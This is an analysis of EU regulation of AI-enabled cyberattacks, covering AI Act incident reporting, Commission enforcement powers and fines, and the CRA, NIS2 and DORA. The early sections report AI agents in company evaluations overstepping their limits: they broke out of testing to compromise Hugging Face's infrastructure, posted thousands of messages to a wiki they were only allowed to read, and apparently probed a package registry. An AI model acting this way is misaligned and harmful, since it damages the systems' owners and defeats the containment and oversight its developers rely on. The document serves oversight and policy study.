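*Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne* (Pană, 2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI's models had compromised Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. OpenAI must have known of its models' involvement by then. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report was due by 27 July, or earlier if OpenAI knew of their involvement before 22 July.

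OpenAI notified the AI Office under the AI Act by 26 August, when Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* linked to a report of the notification. OpenAI could have filed at any point in the preceding month, so it may have been on time or several weeks late. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing the date it received the notification.

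The deadline also fell a few days before 2 August, so the Commission could not yet have enforced it.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. This gap is worrying because a later agent could break in just as easily without causing any of the listed harms. The AI Office would get more warning if the duty to report depended on what the agent did rather than on the outcome.

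Whether the Code's five-day deadline applied to Anthropic would depend on how serious the three intrusions were. A company can include several similar incidents in one report, but it must meet the deadline for the first. Documents handed over voluntarily would satisfy the reporting duty only if they arrived in time and contained the information an initial report requires.

### Two earlier incidents that came to light in September

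Reports in September described two more incidents at OpenAI, both from May. The incidents show how differently a company and outsiders can judge seriousness.

A report published on 4 September described how thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a wiki (a website that its users can edit) belonging to German software developers. The agents had permission to read the site but not to change it, yet they posted about 18,000 messages on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

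Hennis found it hard to fit this event into Article 3(49), since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with messages is far from serious harm to property. That seems right. It is less clear whether the takeover was a serious breach under the Code, but a cautious signatory would have reported it because the owners had lost control of a website and many agents were involved.

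Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which Hennis took to mean a report about the wiki. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident. The simplest explanation is that Regnier was referring to the Hugging Face report, but The Brussels Times does not quote him closely enough to be sure.

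The other incident involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

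The agents' attempt was at least a near miss by the researchers' account, but there may have been nothing to report by OpenAI's. The AI Office would need the agents' records to decide between them.

Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach appeared to be OpenAI's most serious known incident. On 16 September OpenAI published more cases of its models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

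Both May incidents also show a weakness in the deadlines. The period begins only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it may never begin if the company monitors its agents poorly. According to Hennis, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company spoke publicly. The agents had been active there since the spring. The Code suggests monitoring public forums and software repositories, among other methods, but does not require any particular one. Such monitoring might have revealed both incidents much sooner.

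Regnier warned in September that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they would take. A good report on the Hugging Face breach would therefore list each change to OpenAI's testing, along with who was responsible for it and when it would be in place. The AI Office could not check a general statement such as "We are strengthening our safeguards".

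### When the Commission requested information, and from whom

News reports give different dates for the Commission's requests. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, while Stanciuc writes that it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

The Commission had already sent its first requests when Virkkunen spoke to Euractiv in August. She said they had gone to some developers of the "most advanced" models, but did not name the companies. Constantin reports that on 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She was describing requests already sent, so her remarks are not evidence that enforcement began in October.

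The Commission's remark in early December about the two companies' replies confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

The Commission had probably sent the companies a second set of questions by 9 October, but its public statements do not confirm this. That day, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. According to Stanciuc, who cites Bloomberg's sources, the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Virkkunen did not mention such questions in August, which suggests they came later.

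### What the requests covered

Virkkunen described three subjects for the general requests:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies respond to outsiders' safety recommendations.
- **Monitoring:** how companies track the use of their models after release.

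The Commission's emphasis on security seems to have shifted. In August Virkkunen said the main concern was preventing people or AI from stealing a model. By October she also described questions about containment, which are much closer to what went wrong in the summer.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Those requests are unrelated to the breaches, so the figure of "over 30 companies" in a report is not a count of companies suspected of losing control of their agents.

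Euronews reported that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging their voluntary documents insufficient, but the office does not appear to have explained publicly what was missing. The question about EU-based victims may be a clue, since a company can describe the technical events of a breach well without identifying everyone affected. The identity of the victims matters for deciding whether the breach infringed EU data protection law and whether it had an impact on the EU market.

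A formal request carries a deadline and possible fines, so the Office could also have good reason to use one for facts that a company had already volunteered.

### The position on 6 December 2026

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could open that month, though the decision might be delayed until January.

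The scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October also covered how well people can monitor models and what happens when AI systems improve themselves, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules, according to Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews.

On the same day, Noovo Info published an AFP report, *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026), on EU concerns that fierce global competition was leaving companies too little time and money to test their models properly. Both of these breaches happened during tests, so more testing would not have been enough to prevent them, and the companies also needed to contain the models they were testing.

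Any case seems more likely to concern poor risk assessment than late reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A reporting case would be simpler in one respect, because the Commission knows when it received OpenAI's report and can demand records showing when the company learned of the breach. But the Commission would have to show that the breach led to a harm listed in Article 3(49). OpenAI could also reply that it reported the incident before anyone could force it to.

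## Ordering changes, restricting a model and imposing fines

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to change its practices, restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also impose a fine. As of 6 December 2026, it had not publicly taken any of these steps against a provider of a general-purpose model, although Stanciuc reports that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may be close. Parts of the rules are unclear, and the courts do not appear to have interpreted them yet.

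### The three measures in Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may "request" of a provider where "necessary and appropriate". These requests are in practice binding, because a provider that refuses risks a fine.

| Measure | Extra condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | Complete missing technical documentation |
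| (b) Reduce a risk | An Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | Add filters that block requests for exploits |
| (c) Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None | Sell the model only to vetted security teams |

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the four extra duties for models with systemic risk. The AI Act describes those duties as "in addition to" the ones in Articles 53 and 54, so a reference to those two articles can hardly include them. On this reading, the Commission can use point (a) to order a company to finish its documentation, but not to redo a poor cyber test.

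Lawmakers may have meant point (b) to deal with systemic risk instead, but it requires an evaluation under Article 92 first. AISI's published results or the company's own Model Report could give the Commission a reason to evaluate the model, but could not replace the evaluation. Since an evaluation would probably take months, point (b) is a slow way to get new safeguards.

The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55. A fine punishes the provider for the poor test without directly ordering a new one, although the provider would risk another fine if it did not fix the breach.

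Point (c) allows the most drastic measures but does not require an evaluation. In the hospital example, suppose the Commission wants only vetted security teams to use the model to search for flaws. Ordering the provider to build a filter would be mitigation under point (b), which requires an evaluation, while ordering it to sell the model only to vetted teams would restrict availability under point (c), which does not. The provider could object that the Commission chose point (c) to avoid the evaluation. The Commission would have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, and a court would probably expect much stronger evidence for a recall than for this restriction.

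### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce an EU-level risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle a case without a finding that it broke the rules.

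Securing commitments can be much faster than carrying out an evaluation. The closest precedents come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. On 22 April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to impose interim measures over TikTok Lite, a version of its app. According to the European Commission's list of enforcement actions, the Commission responded two days later to TikTok's suspension of the disputed functions, and accepted binding commitments on 5 August, 105 days after its warning.

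Vague commitments achieve little. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the shopping platform AliExpress settled parts of an investigation with commitments in June 2025. The Commission still fined it a year later for broader failings, and found that the commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. A model provider's promise to "strengthen cyber safeguards" would have the same weakness. A better commitment might have outside testers attack the model's filters every month, and require the company to suspend the riskiest functions if more than 1 in 100 attacks succeeded.

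It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider simply for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", but a commitment is something the provider offers. If the Commission had closed proceedings, it could reopen them.

### Urgent measures before a case opens

The Commission can act faster in urgent cases under Article 5(3) of its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, it may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

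Uuk strongly supported this power because failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies that build on it and their users. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called for the power to be removed, arguing that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules allow such measures only against AI systems.

The industry association has a serious legal argument. An implementing act can set out how to apply a law but cannot add new powers to it. The Commission based this regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A ban on releasing a model is hard to describe as either. In the DSA, by contrast, lawmakers wrote the power to order interim measures into the law itself.

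The Commission's best reply is that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it restrict a model, so Article 5(3) only sets out how to do so in an emergency. This argument is fairly strong for a ban on release, but weaker for other interim measures, such as ordering new safeguards, because Article 93 requires an evaluation for those.

The choice of legal instrument can decide a case. In September 2025 the General Court, which hears most companies' challenges to Commission decisions, annulled the supervisory fees that Meta and TikTok had to pay under the DSA. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission should have adopted its method for counting users in a delegated act, a different type of legal measure from the one it used. The court found no error in the obligation to pay. The comparison with Article 5(3) is imperfect, because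 the fee case concerned which type of measure should have contained a rule, while here the Act may not grant the power at all.

CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. Providers probably have that right anyway, because Article 94 of the Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, applies Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation to model providers. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

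The power has two practical gaps:

- The Commission can use it only before opening proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, but the Commission kept it. The DSA works the other way round, since opening proceedings is what allows interim measures, as the Commission explained in a statement quoted by datalawgy, in *DSA tracker #8*.
- Article 101 contains no specific fine for ignoring an interim measure.

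A cautious Commission would therefore also base an urgent ban on Article 93(1)(c), which is in the Act itself and carries a fine.

### What withdrawal achieves

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that Article 93(1)(c) was the only binding provision among them for halting a general-purpose model. The article covers the model's availability on the market but does not let the Commission switch off copies that are already running.

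This hardly matters if the provider runs the model on its own servers, because it can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did after the US export order in June. Anthropic restored access in stages after training a classifier to screen requests and block the known way around Fable 5's safeguards. Perez points out that laws on stopping AI rarely cover this kind of gradual return, and Article 93 doesn't either. An order to withdraw a model should therefore state what evidence would allow the provider to bring it back.

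Withdrawal achieves much less once people have downloaded the weights. The provider can remove the official download and stop publishing improved versions, which would make the model harder for new users to find. Existing copies would still work, and a ransomware group would have no reason to delete its own. Even a company's claim that it has deleted a model is hard to check. Perez describes US cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, ordered companies to delete models and had to rely on their sworn statements.

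CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models. That is largely true after release, but before release the provider can comply by not uploading the weights. The Commission would need evidence of the danger before release, and under the Code it may not receive the Model Report until release day.

### The procedure for imposing a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds for a fine. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently when it:

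- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give access for an evaluation

The Commission opens proceedings and investigates, though it may use its other powers before opening them. It then sends the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach. The provider has at least 21 days to reply. If it received the findings on 1 March 2027, the period would start on 2 March and end on 22 March at the earliest.

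The draft regulation gave providers a minimum of 14 days to reply, while CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks, and up to two months for complex cases. A provider can request an extension before the deadline. The reply may be no longer than 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, excluding annexes that serve purely as evidence. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit, but the adopted text has no such exception. In a dispute over cyber tests, the provider would have to fit its argument in the 50 pages and put its test records in the annexes.

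After receiving the findings, the provider can request access to the Commission's file. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the other documents without redactions, and they may not share them with the provider. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold some documents even from these advisers, and it does not disclose its internal papers. These limits are sensible when a file contains working exploits or a competitor's secrets, but they also mean that the engineers who know the model best may never see some of the Commission's evidence.

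If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine or other decision under Article 101, it must close the proceedings. It can reopen them if, for example, the provider breaks binding commitments, the decision to close them relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Commission could therefore reopen a case if an update made a model much better at hacking. CCIA Europe wanted cases reopened only for significant new evidence, but the regulation's list of grounds is not exhaustive.

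The Commission has five years to impose a fine, from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart the five years, up to a total of ten. For example, if a provider gave a misleading answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032. If it requested more documents on 1 March 2030, it would have until 1 March 2035. Further steps could extend this to 1 March 2037, or later if a court case suspended the period.

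### How large a fine can be

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 100 million | EUR 3 million | EUR 15 million |
| EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million |
| EUR 20 billion | EUR 600 million | EUR 600 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that, the smaller the company's turnover, the larger the share of it the maximum fine represents, reaching 15% at a turnover of EUR 100 million. Article 101 does not set a lower maximum for small companies.

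Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for refusing to provide information or access, although Christoph reports one of 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million. Those figures may come from Article 99, which sets them for giving misleading information to national authorities and certification bodies. The error matters because a company with EUR 20 billion in turnover would face a fine of at most EUR 200 million under the 1% figure, and might decide that refusing access was cheaper than revealing a serious breach.

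The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also take into account commitments the provider made under Article 93 or a code of practice. A signatory that kept its commitments could reasonably ask for a lower fine.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply. Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out grounds, a procedure or a maximum for them. The adopted regulation doesn't either, so the Commission would have a weak legal basis for charging a model provider by the day.

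### Likely pace, judging by the Digital Services Act

By early November 2026 the Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA:

| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Time from opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025, EUR 120 million | Almost 24 months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 28 May 2026, EUR 200 million | 19 months |
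| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026, EUR 550 million | 28 months |

At the same pace, a case against a model provider that opened in December 2026 would lead to a fine between mid-2028 and spring 2029. The fine could come later, because the table leaves out cases that are still running. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and had not fined it under the DSA by November 2026. *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions* (Newman and Brandstätter, 2026) counts 13 preliminary findings by June 2026, when the Commission had imposed only two fines.

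The Temu case is the closest parallel to a breach of Article 55. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that the fine relied heavily on flaws in Temu's 2024 assessment of systemic risks from illegal products. Jahangir reports that in the AliExpress case, the Commission found that the company had overstated how well its detection systems worked. A model provider that exaggerated the strength of its cyber filters could face a similar accusation.

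Jahangir also notes that the Commission took the early stage of DSA enforcement into account when it set the AliExpress fine. The first fines under the AI Act may likewise be well below the maximum.

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November, so a fine two years later would probably concern a model that few people still used. The fine could deter other providers, but it would do little to reduce the model's cyber risk. The Commission needs commitments or a restriction within weeks to reduce that risk.

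### What a provider can argue

A provider investigated for breaches during testing will probably argue first that the Act did not yet apply to its model. If the model was on the market before August 2025, the provider can also cite the transition period, which runs until August 2027.

For a newer model, the provider could argue that a fine would be retroactive if the conduct ended before the Commission gained its powers in August 2026. The Commission might reply that the fines had been in the Act for two years by then. The provider's argument seems stronger, but it would not help a provider that left a poor risk assessment uncorrected into September 2026.

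A provider can also argue that it was not negligent if its records show that it tested its model thoroughly and was surprised by a new ability. That argument would fail if its own staff had warned of the danger before release. The provider could also dispute that its model adds much risk. Anthropic objected to the US order in June partly by arguing that other public models had comparable abilities. The same objection could help a provider resist an order under Article 93, if test results supported it.

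Finally, the provider can take the Commission to court. X, its parent companies and Elon Musk challenged the first DSA fine in three cases filed on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. Bitdefender reports that X complained of an "incomplete and superficial investigation", procedural errors and breaches of its rights of defence. A model provider would probably make similar arguments.

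If a provider challenges a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it under Article 101. Challenging an order to withdraw a model does not automatically suspend the order. The provider would have to ask the court for a suspension and keep the model off the market in the meantime.

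## Other EU laws that deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks

The AI Act governs the company that provides a model. The Commission cannot use it to make a software company fix a flaw or a bank install the fix. Other EU laws apply to organisations that make, run or depend on software, and these organisations have the same duties whether or not an attacker used AI.

| Law | Whom it concerns | Main duty | First deadline |
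|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 critical sectors | Manage cyber risk and report significant incidents | 24 hours |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, and their critical technology suppliers | Manage technology risk and report major incidents | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major |
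| Cybersecurity Act | ENISA | Sets out the agency's tasks | None |

According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI Act and the CRA help ensure that companies build and maintain models and products securely, while NIS2 and DORA protect the critical sectors that use them. The Commission considers this framework able to cope with new technology "if implemented effectively". This condition matters because only 21 of the 27 member states had passed national laws to implement NIS2 by May 2026, according to figures that IAPP cites, and most of the CRA does not apply until 11 December 2027.

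### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, before most of its other requirements. Manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect a product's security, and any "actively exploited vulnerability". ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines such a vulnerability as a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission.

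A manufacturer therefore has to report a flaw only if attackers use it. If a frontier model finds 1,000 flaws in a product and attackers use one of them, the manufacturer has to report only that one. It is less clear whether the manufacturer has to report a flaw when an AI agent escapes from a test and exploits it without anyone intending an attack, because the agent's developer may not count as a malicious actor.

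The manufacturer must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available

A manufacturer that reports a severe incident instead has a month from the fuller notification to send its final report.

Manufacturers file reports through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA runs. Each report goes to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT forwards the report to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available. It can delay forwarding it if spreading the details would create a greater security risk.

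A customer complaint or a news story can start the 24-hour reporting deadline, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Manufacturers must also report exploited flaws in products they no longer support, although they need not search old products for such flaws. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report, which is too broad because a hospital that only uses the product has no duty under the CRA.

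Because the CRA's obligations take effect on different dates, manufacturers have to report exploited flaws but not fix them until December 2027. The deadline for the final report depends on when a fix or mitigation is available, so a manufacturer that never produces one never reaches that deadline.

### NIS2

NIS2 is a directive, so each member state must write it into national law, and the details differ. It covers 11 sectors of high criticality, such as energy, health and banking, and 7 other critical sectors, such as food and waste management. An organisation is classed as "essential" or "important" depending mainly on its sector and size. Both have similar duties, but authorities can inspect essential entities at any time, while they normally need signs that an important entity has broken the rules before they examine it.

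The duty most relevant to AI-enabled attacks is to manage cyber risk, which includes handling vulnerabilities and checking suppliers. The directive sets no deadline for installing security updates, so a national authority has to judge whether, for example, a hospital that took three weeks was too slow. The answer may change as attackers get faster.

Organisations must also report significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and a final report within a month of the notification.

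### DORA

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 and replaces NIS2's risk management and reporting rules for financial firms. A bank must first decide whether an incident is major, using criteria such as the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and the data lost. If the incident is major, the bank must send an initial notification within four hours of that decision and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. If it decides that the incident is major only after those 24 hours, it still has four hours from the decision to send the notification.

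The bank sends an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

Under DORA, banks remain responsible for the risks that their technology suppliers create. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, directly oversee the suppliers they have designated as critical. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) reports that the authorities have begun asking these suppliers how they handle the risks from frontier models and plan to include such threats in their 2027 examinations.

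### The Cybersecurity Act and ENISA's mandate

The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave ENISA a permanent mandate to advise on policy, support cooperation between national authorities and prepare certification schemes. It did not give the agency power to order a company to fix software or hand over a model, so ENISA had to negotiate for access to the AI model Mythos. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes this as petitioning a private American lab for a seat.

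In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. Under the proposal, ENISA would issue early alerts about threats, offer more help with vulnerabilities and support companies recovering from ransomware. None of these tasks would let it demand access to an AI model. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission had also proposed that ENISA run a single entry point through which organisations could report an incident under several laws at once.

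Neither proposal has legal effect until the Parliament and the Council adopt it. The NIS2 deadlines above come from the 2022 directive, and the DORA deadlines come from detailed rules published in 2025. Because several amendments are under discussion, companies should check the current consolidated texts before building these deadlines into their procedures.

### A flaw exploited at a bank

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a provider's frontier model finds a serious flaw in the remote-access product from the hospital example, which a large Spanish bank also uses. The provider tells the maker, a Dutch company, the same day, although none of these laws requires it to. Criminals find the same flaw before the maker has fixed it.

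The bank notices an intruder at 09:00 on Tuesday 9 March and classifies the incident as major at 14:00. At 16:00 it sends the maker records that clearly show the flaw being exploited. A hospital discovers an intruder in its own systems at 10:00 the next day. The maker releases a fix on 15 March.

The table assumes that everyone uses all the time allowed.

| Deadline | Who must report | To whom | Law |
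|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 18:00 | Bank: initial notification | Spanish financial supervisor, which passes it to the European Central Bank (ECB) | DORA |
| 10 March, 16:00 | Maker: early warning | Dutch CSIRT and ENISA | CRA |
| 11 March, 10:00 | Hospital: early warning | Its national CSIRT or authority | NIS2 |
| 12 March, 16:00 | Maker: full notification | Dutch CSIRT and ENISA | CRA |
| 12 March, 18:00 | Bank: intermediate report | Spanish financial supervisor | DORA |
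| 13 March, 10:00 | Hospital: notification | Its national CSIRT or authority | NIS2 |
| 29 March | Maker: final report | Dutch CSIRT and ENISA | CRA |
| 12 April | Bank: final report | Spanish financial supervisor | DORA |
| 13 April | Hospital: final report | Its national CSIRT or authority | NIS2 |

The maker must tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. The bank must tell its clients without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests. If the intruders took personal data, the EU's general data protection law may also require the bank to notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours.

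The maker's deadlines depend on whether the bank contacts it. DORA's reporting rules do not require the bank to do so, and if the bank had reported only to its supervisor, the maker might have learned of the attack days later through the authorities or another victim. A bank that suspects a flaw in a supplier's product should therefore call the supplier on the first day.

The AI Office does not appear in the table. If the criminals had used the provider's model and the provider had signed the Code of Practice, it would have to report a serious breach to the Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, but it might never learn this. ENISA's published list of fields for CRA reports includes the nature of the exploit and, if known, the attacker, but not whether an AI model found or exploited the flaw. A maker could add this to its description if it thought to do so. Adding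 an optional question about AI would be an easy improvement.

These reports will rarely arrive in time to help the first victim. In advice published in July, ENISA (2026) cites industry research in which the median time from an intruder's first access to the theft of data was 72 minutes. If the intruder entered the bank's systems at 09:00, the data could be stolen by 10:12, almost eight hours before the first report is due. The reports are more useful to the next bank or hospital, provided the authorities pass on the warning quickly.

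### What authorities advised or required in 2026

The ECB made the firmest demand. On 7 July, the chair of its Supervisory Board wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October, setting out resources, responsibilities and dates. The plans had to cover faster patching, better detection of intruders and checks on whether suppliers could keep up, as well as longer-term work such as replacing old systems.

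The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire for banks on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, so that staff could concentrate on the new threats. It planned to compare the action plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported in November that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of banks, and that nearly three-quarters had received poor supervisory scores. The review may contain little information about the new plans, which were due only three weeks earlier.

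The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the whole financial system, published a warning about frontier models on the same day as the ECB's letter. According to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, a notice from Malta's financial regulator (MFSA), the ESRB also saw a strategic risk in the EU's dependence on non-EU AI providers. The ESAs supported the warning.

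The ESAs followed on 31 July with examples of what financial firms could do. They suggested that firms:

- move from periodic to continuous scanning for flaws
- automate patches for high-risk systems, with testing and a way to undo a bad update
- extend patching to backup and disaster recovery systems
- rehearse attacks that hit several systems at once

The annex containing these examples "does not establish additional requirements", and firms can adapt the examples to their size. A small insurer that ignored one of them would not break DORA for that reason alone, but it would need another way to manage the risk.

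ENISA's advice covered every sector and was also non-binding. The agency told organisations to assume that attackers were already inside their networks and to aim to detect and respond to an intrusion within minutes. That target is realistic for a major bank with a security team on duty at night, but many hospitals would struggle to meet it. ENISA also urged national authorities to scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses themselves. At EU level, it proposed common benchmarks for testing advanced models, including cyber ranges and simulated attacks that combine several flaws.

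ENISA also quoted national agencies. The Dutch cybersecurity centre saw a structural change in the speed of attack and defence. Its Irish counterpart advised organisations to check what equipment and software they have, patch it with more discipline and look for unsupported components. Belgium's agency thought the EU particularly exposed because it has many small companies in closely connected supply chains.

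Some people in finance evidently thought this was too little. On 3 December, Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

### No duty to share the flaws a model finds

A provider may learn of thousands of serious flaws before anyone else, but none of these laws clearly requires it to report flaws in other companies' software to EU authorities. The CRA requires the product's manufacturer to report a flaw, but only once attackers exploit it. NIS2 requires member states to adopt policies on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maker agree on a fix before publishing details, but it does not require a provider to take part.

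The AI Act does not fill the gap either. Under the Code of Practice, a Model Report must describe what a model can do, but it does not have to list every flaw the model has found. The AI Office could learn of some flaws by requesting test records, if it needed them to assess compliance, but this would be an indirect way to warn hospitals.

Under the CRA, anyone may voluntarily report flaws, threats and near misses. But according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), ENISA had postponed this function to a later phase when the platform opened. A provider could still contact the software maker or a national CSIRT directly.

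A duty to share would help authorities notice when power companies, banks and hospitals use the same flawed component, and decide whom to help first. It would also create a central list of unfixed flaws that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The CRA already addresses this risk by letting manufacturers, in exceptional circumstances, limit what ENISA sees at first. Any duty for providers would need similar protection, and enough staff to review the information.

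### More flaws than people can fix

Staffing may be the harder problem. One organisation told ENISA that its number of CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) had risen from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to almost 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, it found about 500 a day. At one hour per flaw, checking them all would take more than 60 specialists working eight-hour days, not counting the time needed to write fixes.

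Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies depend on, and their projects have fewer people to spare. ENISA reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shut down their disclosure programme in January 2026 because they could not handle the number of vulnerability reports. The Internet Bug Bounty programme paused new submissions. Many of the AI-generated reports at the time were repetitive or wrong. Their quality has since improved, which is good for security but does not reduce the work, because maintainers cannot dismiss a correct report.

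Maintainers can no longer safely set aside minor flaws either, since a model may combine several of them into a working attack. Each fix also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed, then attack organisations that have not yet updated. Those organisations often test updates and wait for a manager's approval before installing them. If they skip these steps, a faulty update may take down the systems they wanted to protect.

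Regulators face a similar backlog. ENISA warned that simultaneous surges in incidents could exceed what national authorities can handle, and asked how authorities should set priorities when every incident meets the legal threshold. It also acknowledged that it might need more capacity itself.

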